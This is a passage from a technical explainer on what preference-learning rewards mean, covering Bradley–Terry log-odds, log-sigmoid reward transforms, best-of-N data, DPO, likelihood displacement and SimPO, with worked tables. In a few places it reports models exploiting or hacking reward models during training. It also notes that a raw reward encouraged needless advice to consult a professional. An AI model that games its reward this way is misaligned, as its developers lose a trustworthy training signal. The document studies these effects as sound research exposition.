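where logit p = log(p/(1−p)) is the log-odds. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but now r is the log-odds of success plus an unknown constant, and exp(r) is proportional to the odds of success instead of the probability.

The difference can be large. If the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, only y1 succeeds in 45 per cent of cases and only y2 succeeds in 5 per cent, so the preference rate is 0.9. Weighting by exp(r) favours y1 by 9 to 1, while conditioning on success favours it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. All the pairs in this table have the same preference rate:

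| Success rate of y1 | Success rate of y2 | Preference for y1 | Ratio of exp(r) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 0.0109 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.3 |

If k is the ratio of exp(r) for two responses, the ratio of their success rates is k − (k − 1)p1. The ratio of success rates is close to k when success is rare and falls towards 1 as success becomes certain. Weighting by exp(r) is therefore a good approximation to conditioning on success for hard mathematics problems, which the reference model seldom solves. For everyday questions, which the model usually answers acceptably, it greatly exaggerates small differences.

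More comparisons would not show which row of the table applies. Hamilton and colleagues explain why using the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the log-odds that a candidate passes a test are the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. When exactly one of two candidates passes, the difficulty cancels, and the probability that a given one passed depends only on the difference in their abilities. Here the responses are the candidates and the rater's standard is the test, so the unknown constant in the reward reflects how strict that standard is. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) applies the same result to test questions. It compares two questions using only the people who answered exactly one of them correctly, and these comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

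Raters often have to choose even when both responses succeed or both fail. If they choose at random in those cases, a response with a success rate of 0.9 beats one with a rate of 0.5 only 70 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward gap is smaller than the difference in log-odds of success. Letting raters declare a tie removes the random choices, but it may not show how often responses succeed. Rates of 0.9 and 0.5 produce ties half the time, and so do rates of 0.5 and 0.1. To tell these cases apart, raters would have to say whether tied responses were both good or both bad. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, both succeed in 45 per cent of comparisons and both fail in 5 per cent, while with 0.5 and 0.1 these figures are reversed.

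### Recovering the missing constant

The log-odds also appear when developers build comparisons from responses that someone has already marked as good or bad. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate distributions. The reward is then, up to a constant,

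r(x,y) = log( probability of y among chosen responses / probability of y among rejected responses )

For example, the earlier fact-checker passes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and it passes 69 per cent of the reference model's responses overall. Suppose developers pair a random response that passed with a random one that failed.

| Response | Share of passes | Share of fails | Ratio of shares | Odds of passing |
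|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 9 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Each ratio is the response's odds of passing multiplied by 0.31/0.69, the overall odds of failing. A developer who kept the overall pass rate can undo that multiplication and recover all three pass probabilities. A developer cannot work out the pass rate from the pairs alone, because every pair has exactly one pass and one fail.

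Training on these scores with β = 1 would weight each response by its odds, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. This tilted distribution differs from the distribution of responses that pass, which is given by the shares of passes in the table. A developer might well prefer the tilted distribution, though, because its pass rate is higher, at 86 per cent against 77.

### Converting a preference score into a log-probability

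Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected, and report good results from more than 12,000 runs comparing it with Bradley–Terry training. A correct ranking is enough for selecting the best of several samples, but the KL-regularised objective also depends on the size of the gap between two rewards, which determines how far the probabilities of the two responses move apart. Every row of the first table has the same ranking, yet the factor by which conditioning favours y1 ranges from 1.08 to 8.3.

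Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead start from conditioning and work out which reward would produce it. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response. Since conditioning requires a log-probability as the reward, they use

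u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log probability that raters prefer a response y to a fixed reference response y_ref is u = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), the log-sigmoid transform of a centred reward. Both scores contain the same unknown constant, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Because the reference is fixed, only y varies, and developers could check the probability of a win by showing raters y next to the reference. When the KL penalty has weight β = 1, training on u amounts to conditioning the original model on a win against the reference.

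The transform matters most for responses that are already good. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, then at β = 1 the raw reward r weights the better one about 10 times as heavily as the other, while u weights it only 1.01 times as heavily. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect such a small difference. For responses far below the reference, u rises almost as fast as r, so improving them is still strongly rewarded.

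The choice of reference response sets the offset, which changed the logistic posterior in the previous section. In that example, C is the least probable response if the reference is A and the most probable if the reference is C. With a reference that scores 6, the posterior matches the tilted distribution to two decimal places, because responses rarely beat such a strong reference and the exponential closely approximates the logistic function when success is rare.

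Wang and colleagues tested the transform on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using human comparisons of how helpful and how harmless responses were. For harmlessness, the reference was a polite refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt. Two separate evaluator models, neither used in training, scored the results. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw reward. It also reduced the model's tendency to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

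Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because it only shifts each prompt's rewards by a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw reward, so the level at which the reward flattens matters. But flattening at a sensible level could also reduce reward hacking for reasons unrelated to conditioning, so these results support using the transform more strongly than they support interpreting it as conditioning.

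### Adding rewards to require several qualities

Treating the transformed rewards as log-probabilities also gives their sum a clear meaning. If the judgements of a given response are independent, as with the two fact-checkers in the previous section, the sum is the log-probability that the response meets every criterion.

Sums of raw scores lack this property. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats its helpfulness and harmlessness references with probability 0.9 each with another whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. The product of the odds is 81 for both, so the raw sum treats them as equally good. The probabilities of meeting both criteria are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. With raw scores, a very high score on one criterion can fully offset a low score on the other.

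Helpfulness and harmlessness may be strongly related across responses without violating this independence assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, a rater in a strict mood marks the same response down on both.

How much a violation of independence matters depends on the probabilities. If a balanced response has a probability of 0.9 of meeting each of two criteria, its probability of meeting both must be between 0.8 and 0.9, however the criteria are related. For a response with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, it must be between 0.44 and 0.45. The balanced response therefore remains more likely to meet both, by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.0. With two probabilities of 0.5, however, the probability of meeting both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the value of 0.25 given by assuming independence could be badly wrong.

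In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win only when it scored above the starting model's median on both. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum won more often, and its responses scored more evenly on the two criteria. It also did better when they simply generated up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest total. That method leaves little room for reward hacking, so they attribute the gain mainly to requiring both qualities. However, the definition of a win closely resembles the training goal, so winning is weak evidence of other aspects of quality.

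### How best-of-N sampling changes the reward

The way developers choose pairs also affects what the scores mean. A common method is to sample N responses, choose the best and pair it with a worse one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward this produces. They assume that a fixed hidden score determines which response is best. If the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model, the learned reward is, up to a constant,

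r(x,y) = log( probability that y is the best of N samples / probability that y is a single sample )

In this case, exp(r) is proportional to the probability that y beats the other N − 1 samples, given that y is one of the N. The ratio is N times this probability. If the samples came from the reference model, the tilted distribution with β = 1 is exactly the distribution of best-of-N winners. The exponential reading is therefore correct here, but the probability depends on N.

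When individual responses are rare, a response that is better than 90 per cent of the model's output has a chance of about 0.9^(N − 1) of beating N − 1 others, and one that is better than half of the output has a chance of about 0.5^(N − 1).

| N | Ratio of exp(r) | Implied preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| 16 | about 6,700 | 0.9999 |

The two responses are the same in every row. The large gap at N = 16 comes from how the developers built the dataset, and it does not mean that the better response is thousands of times as likely to be correct. The gap also depends on the model that produced the samples, because it widens when more samples fall between the two responses in quality.

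Developers usually take the rejected response from the same group of N, either at random or by choosing the worst. The Bradley–Terry model then no longer fits exactly, because the hidden score decides every comparison and a given pair always has the same winner. Training can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores, so the scores grow without end if nothing limits them. In practice, their size depends partly on the limits of the network and the training. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the gaps approach those from independent sampling as N grows.

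Large groups can still be useful for learning a ranking. In an experiment with responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same ranking accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 per cent more accurate than N = 8, because larger groups rarely compare responses of middling quality. These experiments measure only how well the reward model ranks responses, and a model can rank them well even when the gaps between its rewards are far too large to use as log-probabilities.

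### When raters disagree

A preference rate of 0.9 can describe a population in which nine people in ten always prefer y1, or one in which everybody prefers y1 nine times in ten. Sun and colleagues show that differences between people are enough to produce the Bradley–Terry model. In their account, each response has a fixed value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each value and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, the share who prefer y1 is σ(r1 − r2). With one judgement per pair, the data would look the same if each rater were inconsistent.

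Raters can disagree about how often responses are acceptable and still give the same preference comparisons. Suppose lenient raters accept two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and strict raters accept them with probabilities 0.09 and 0.0109. When exactly one response is accepted, both groups prefer the first 90 per cent of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry model fits everyone. If the groups are equal in size, the overall acceptance rates are about 0.50 and 0.26, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Neither the exponentiated score, which gives 9 to 1, nor one group's acceptance rates would describe the whole population.

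The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent some other disagreements among raters. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses D, E, F, another third rank them E, F, D, and the rest rank them F, D, E. Two-thirds of raters then prefer D to E, two-thirds prefer E to F, and two-thirds prefer F to D. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often. If developers compare all three pairs equally often, the responses get equal scores. If they compare only D with E and E with F, the model fits those pairs perfectly but predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer D to F, when only a third do.

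### Reward models that output a distribution

One response to these problems is to replace the single score with a probability distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It takes these from a language model's next-token probabilities for the nine digits, so it needs no additional network layers. The probability that y1 beats y2 is the chance that a rating drawn from y1's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from y2's. A continuous version of the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when each response's score follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, and all the curves have the same shape.

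Even when a model predicts a distribution of ratings for each response, comparisons alone do not determine those distributions. If one response always gets a 5 and another gets a 1 or a 9 with equal probability, each wins half the time, so swapping their distributions would not change the comparison results. The researchers therefore also label the absolute quality of responses as bad, normal or good, and train the model to put its probability on ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. The total probability of ratings from 7 to 9 then estimates how likely an annotator is to call the response good, and other annotators can check this estimate.

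The quality labels improved calibration. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the researchers measured the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. The gap was 26.7 per cent for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6 per cent after training on comparisons, and 5.2 per cent after training on both comparisons and quality labels. They did not report this gap for a Bradley–Terry model. In a separate test on the same language model, replacing their training loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 per cent.

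A distribution with two peaks could represent raters who disagree. The researchers present this as an advantage of their method, but their main experiments do not test it. They also average the ratings into a single reward before using the model, which hides the disagreement. A response that half of raters give a 2 and half give an 8 averages 5, as does one that every rater gives a 5. If an 8 counts as good and a 2 or a 5 does not, the probability of a good rating is 0.5 for the first response and zero for the second. A developer who wanted to condition on "good" would need to use the logarithm of that probability, instead of the average rating, as the reward.

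## Normalisation and rewards defined by log-ratios

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons and takes the change in a response's log-probability as that response's reward. This convention fixes the constant because a model's probabilities always sum to one, but its value does not indicate how good the responses to a prompt are overall.

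### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it. They started from the formula for the tilted distribution, solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, so the probability that a rater prefers response yw to response yl is

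σ( β log( π*(yw|x) / π0(yw|x) ) − β log( π*(yl|x) / π0(yl|x) ) )

The remaining step is to replace the unknown π* with a trainable model πθ. This defines the log-ratio reward, which researchers also call an implicit reward:

rθ(x,y) = β log( πθ(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

For a comparison in which the rater chose yw and rejected yl, the DPO loss is −log σ(rθ(x,yw) − rθ(x,yl)). This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with rθ in place of a separate network's score. Computing it requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained model and the reference model. Each update pushes the log-probability of yw up relative to that of yl, weighted by the probability, under the current rewards, of preferring yl. Both log-probabilities can fall, as long as that of yl falls further.

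Before training, πθ equals π0, so every log-ratio is zero and the model predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The reward gap is then 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, which gives a predicted preference rate of only 53 per cent. For the model to predict 90 per cent, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to increase by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

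In a test on Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for summaries from reinforcement learning with a learned reward.

### The unit-mean constraint

Multiplying π0 by exp(rθ/β) gives back πθ, and the probabilities in πθ sum to one. For responses drawn from the reference model, every log-ratio reward therefore satisfies

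E[ exp(rθ(x,y)/β) ] = Σ π0(y|x) × πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x) = Σ πθ(y|x) = 1

as long as πθ gives no probability to responses that π0 rules out. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a way of selecting one reward function from each family of functions that differ only by a constant per prompt. They prove that every such family contains a log-ratio reward, which one can find by subtracting β log Z(x). In the worked example with β = 1, log Z is 1.03:

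| Response | π0 | r | rθ | exp(rθ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −1.03 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.65 |

The gaps between rewards are unchanged, and the last column averages to 1 under π0.

Because the weights average to 1, they cannot all be below 1, so exp(rθ/β) is not itself a probability unless every weight is exactly 1. It does have a meaning if exp(r/β) is the true probability of some event O given the response. Dividing by Z(x) then gives

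exp(rθ/β) = P(O|x,y) / P(O|x)

which is how many times likelier the event is with this response than with a typical response from the reference model. If training conditions exactly on a pass from the earlier fact-checker, the weights for A, B and C are 1.30, 0.87 and 0.43. Multiplying them by the overall pass rate of 0.69 recovers the pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the trained model does not contain the figure 0.69.

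The constraint also makes the mean log-ratio reward over the trained model's own responses positive whenever the model has changed at all, because this mean equals β KL(πθ‖π0). A developer who tracks it during training will see it rise above zero even if the changes to the model are random.

### Why scores are not comparable across prompts

Suppose every response to one prompt should receive a reward of 5 and every response to another should receive 0. The reward is constant within each prompt, so normalising by Z(x) cancels it. The tilted distribution therefore equals π0 for both prompts, and every log-ratio is zero despite the difference of 5 between the prompts.

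The order of scores can even reverse. Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers to an easy question and two to a hard one, and training conditions exactly on success:

| Question | Probability of success | Log-ratio reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Easy | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Hard | 0.001 | −2.35 |

An answer that fails 98 per cent of the time gets the highest score. This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, but it causes errors when the developer sets a single threshold below which the model should decline to answer, or keeps the highest-scoring prompt-response pairs as training data.

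The missing constant also limits the feedback DPO can use. If a rater gives a single response 7 out of 10, its log-ratio reward should be 7 − β log Z(x), but Z(x) is unknown. *GIFT* (2025) gives this as the reason why DPO relies on pairs and cannot learn from scores for single responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the problem by changing the reward to a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that a response beats. Ignoring ties, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z(x) is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 1 this is 1.72, and a response at the 90th percentile should have a log-ratio reward of 0.9 − log 1.72 ≈ 0.36. But a quantile is still relative to the prompt, so the best of many bad answers scores close to 1. Absolute success rates have to be measured separately, for example by checking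 a sample of the reference model's responses to each prompt.

A log-ratio of zero means only that the model has not moved from π0, which matters on prompts that the reference model already handles well. For a broad family of losses that includes DPO, Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if training brings the model closer to an ideal distribution on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the model away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model already matches it. For example, suppose raters prefer one response to another two-thirds of the time, and the reference model already produces the two in a ratio of 2 to 1. The optimum for DPO with β = 1 is a ratio of 4 to 1. This is wrong if response frequencies should match raters' preferences, as Hu and colleagues intend, but correct if the goal is the tilted distribution.

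### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends on the two responses in a pair only through the ratio of their probabilities. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate the consequences with three responses, here called D, E and F. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain a single comparison, in which E beats D, and F never appears. All three trained models in this table make E three times as probable as D, so they have exactly the same DPO loss:

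| Model | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E gains what D loses | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| D and E both lose | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| D and E almost vanish | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Comparing F with D or E would determine all three probabilities, because we would then know their ratios and they must sum to one. Real datasets usually compare only two of the astronomically many possible responses to a prompt.

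Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls and yet the preferred responses become less probable on average. They call it benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with answers one token long. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs:

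| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The displacement was benign in the last row, where the two answers had opposite meanings. It was often catastrophic when they had similar meanings.

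The reason is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has its own vector. A token's raw score is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of No's vector minus Never's.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how ordinary it is, with No at (2, 1), Never at (3, 0) and Yes at (−2, 1). The difference between No and Never is (−1, 1), meaning "less negative and more ordinary". Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes No's score by −1, Never's by −3 and Yes's by +3. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes become 0.135, 0.001 and 0.864. No is now 126 times as probable as Never, up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually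 answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar hidden embeddings prevented the fall. This worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

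Displacement also makes log-ratios misleading measures of quality. A preferred response that loses probability gets a negative reward, so it is scored as worse than a typical response from the reference model, even though the only evidence about it is favourable. A response that no rater has seen can get the highest reward.

### Holding the pair's total probability constant

To reduce displacement, Im and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

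λ ( log[ (πθ(yw|x) + πθ(yl|x)) / (π0(yw|x) + π0(yl|x)) ] )²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the two responses have the same total probability as under the reference model. In the example, the penalty is zero if E gains the probability that D loses, 1.6λ if F's probability rises to 0.80, and 8.2λ if it rises to 0.96.

Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalisation in the reward. They say that in the example, DPO lowers the likelihoods of D and E and leaves F's unchanged. The sum of the three then drops below one, which inflates F's probability. That could happen with unnormalised scores but not with a language model's probabilities. A softmax converts the model's raw scores into probabilities that sum to one at every step of training, as Im and colleagues themselves state when they introduce the penalty. If D and E together lose 0.5, F immediately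 gains 0.5. The unit-mean constraint also holds during displacement, so the training lacks information about F, not normalisation.

The penalty supplies that information as an assumption. Keeping the pair's total probability constant is equivalent to requiring exp(rθ/β) to average 1 over the two responses, weighted by π0, so the penalty applies the unit-mean constraint to each pair as well as to the whole distribution. This is a sensible default if the pair is typical of the reference model's output, but it is wrong if the responses are both unusually good or both unusually bad. In the worked example, the penalty would oppose the tilted distribution's changes to the pair totals, which rise from 0.5 to 0.82 for B and C and fall from 0.8 to 0.47 for A and B.

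In their experiments, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with a length-normalised version, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its |y| tokens. They normalise because the probability of a response hundreds of tokens long is tiny and very sensitive to small changes. But the modified penalty no longer conserves probability. If the geometric mean for a 200-token response falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the penalty hardly changes, while the probability of the response falls by a factor of 57.

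Im and colleagues also examined which tokens account for the displacement. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. Most tokens barely change, which helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less probable. The outliers also mean that a response's reward can depend mainly on one unimportant token. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the most common outliers included newlines, commas and the word "the".

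They explain that improbable tokens dominate the updates because the gradient is inversely proportional to a token's probability. With a softmax, this effect is limited, because the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability. That slope is about 1,000 times as large for a very improbable token as for one with a probability of 0.999, but it is nearly the same for probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten million.

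On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty shifted the outliers towards zero and improved results. Im and colleagues measured the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the answers, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The benchmark column gives the average change across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which the reference model averages 68.2:

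| Model | Win rate (%) | Change on benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 18.8 | – |
| DPO | 21.7 | −3.3 |
| Length-normalised DPO with penalty | 25.0 | +3.0 |

The modified method's win rate is 15 per cent higher than DPO's in relative terms, although the paper reports a gain of more than 20 per cent. The method differs from DPO in both the penalty and the division by length. In a separate comparison on the same model, length-normalised DPO scored 28.5 without the penalty and 29.4 with it. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, where the full method scores 25.0 rather than 29.4. Still, they suggest that the penalty contributes only a small part of the improvement in win rate.

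The change in outliers did not occur in every model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the penalised method had more extreme outliers than DPO, with an average log-ratio of −6.0 compared with −4.1, but still had a higher win rate.

### Dividing a log-probability by length

Length normalisation is best known from SimPO, a method that also drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward as β times the average log-probability per token:

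r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log πθ(y|x)

SimPO gives two reasons for dividing a response's log-probability by its length. First, without the division, long responses get low rewards because their probabilities are products of more terms. When a rater prefers the longer response, training then has to inflate its probability to make up for its length. Second, the reward should match what the model is likely to write. Among the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response. This can happen because DPO's reward is a log-ratio, which measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. If a preferred response rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and a rejected one of the same length falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the preferred one has a much higher reward but is still ten times less probable.

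Dividing by length makes a large practical difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5 per cent when trained with SimPO, 11.9 per cent when the division was removed, and 15.1 per cent when trained with DPO. Meng and colleagues found that the version without the division produced long, repetitive text.

The resulting score is useful for ranking, but its exponential is not the probability of the response. At β = 1, the exponential is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token in a response has a probability of 0.9, the response's probability is 0.35 at 10 tokens and 0.00003 at 100 tokens, but the geometric mean is 0.9 at both lengths. The geometric means also do not sum to one across all possible responses. If a model samples one of two equally likely tokens at each of ten positions, each of the 1,024 possible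 responses has a probability of 1/1,024 and a geometric mean of 0.5, so the geometric means sum to 512.

SimPO also subtracts a margin γ from the reward gap, so its formula for the preference probability is σ(r(x,yw) − r(x,yl) − γ). With γ = 1 and equal rewards, the formula gives each response a probability of 0.27 of being preferred to the other. These two probabilities sum to 0.54 instead of one, so the formula sets a target for training and does not predict how often raters prefer a response.

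Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of SimPO from a uniform reference distribution. The reward is then α log πθ(y|x) + α log Z(x), where α is the temperature, and Z(x) cancels between two responses as it does in DPO. They stress that the margin and the division by length are practical additions that do not follow from this derivation. Division by length does not follow because, if α is replaced with α/|y|, the log Z(x) terms cancel only when the two responses are equally long or Z(x) is 1.

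Çağatan and Akgün also used a uniform reference in reinforcement learning on newly generated summaries, again dividing the penalty by length. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every version exploited the reward model and failed to beat the starting model. Training with the usual KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times as high. They ran each configuration only once. They suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because its fixed dataset and margin partly replace the restraint that a reference model provides.

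### How log-ratio rewards generalise

A developer can also turn a language model into an explicit reward model by adding a reward head, a final layer that converts the hidden embedding of the whole prompt and response into a number. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss.

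In a controlled experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Reward models with reward heads and those that used log-ratios both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the models with reward heads still got every pair right, while the log-ratio models got about 2 per cent right. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the log-ratio models systematically preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

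Razin and colleagues trace this to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of one word at a given position lowers the probability of the alternatives, including its synonyms. A reward head has no such competition because it scores the hidden embedding, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

They also trained on two public datasets, one of general chat and one of mathematics. The table gives the share of pairs that each type ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

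| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples of the same kind | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Log-ratio rewards were much less accurate when the wording changed but the subject did not. They were more accurate when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. These accuracies do not show whether either type of reward gives gaps of the right size.

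A log-ratio model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The log-ratio model recognised correct routes in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, slightly more than the 98.0 per cent for a reward head, but it could not produce a single correct route. A response whose probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸ has a high log-ratio, although the model will still almost never write it.

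Another limitation is that a real network can represent only some distributions, although any reward can be written as the log-ratio of some distribution, up to a constant per prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the closest reward the network can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In its example, three equally likely responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the probability of one of the first two only by lowering that of the other.

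Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first response and the third. At β = 10, DPO fits them by setting θ to 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 33 to 30 per cent, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. Unlimited data would not help, even from raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Maximising the KL-regularised objective with the true rewards in the same one-parameter model sets θ to about −0.05, which raises the probability of the best response to 35 per cent and the average reward to 2.02.

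The guarantee from Korbak and colleagues, that maximising penalised reward finds the closest available match to the tilted distribution, therefore does not extend to DPO. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would set θ to −0.05 as well. The rewards it infers can thus change with which pairs are compared, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express, and their version matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

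## Process rewards read off prefix probabilities

A log-ratio reward is a sum over tokens, so stopping the sum early gives a score for a partial response, or prefix. Developers can use this to get a process reward, a score for each step of a solution, without step labels. Several papers describe the score as a value function, and some treat it as the probability that a step is correct.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) notes that the term "process reward model" is used both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. These quantities can differ widely. If a model makes an arithmetic slip that it usually notices two lines later, the step is wrong but the chance of a right answer is still high. Conversely, the first step can be correct on a problem that the model almost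 never solves. Prefix log-ratios are closer to the chance of eventual success, but they equal its logarithm, up to scale and offset, only under certain conditions.

### Values and advantages of single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a series of decisions, as in Levine's model, with the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. If the reward comes only at the end, the best penalised reward obtainable from s is

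V*(s) = β log E[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ], averaging over the reference model's completions of s

This is β log Z(x) with the partial response added to the prompt. Let Q*(s,a) be the value after choosing token a. The formula for the tilted distribution, applied to one token, then gives

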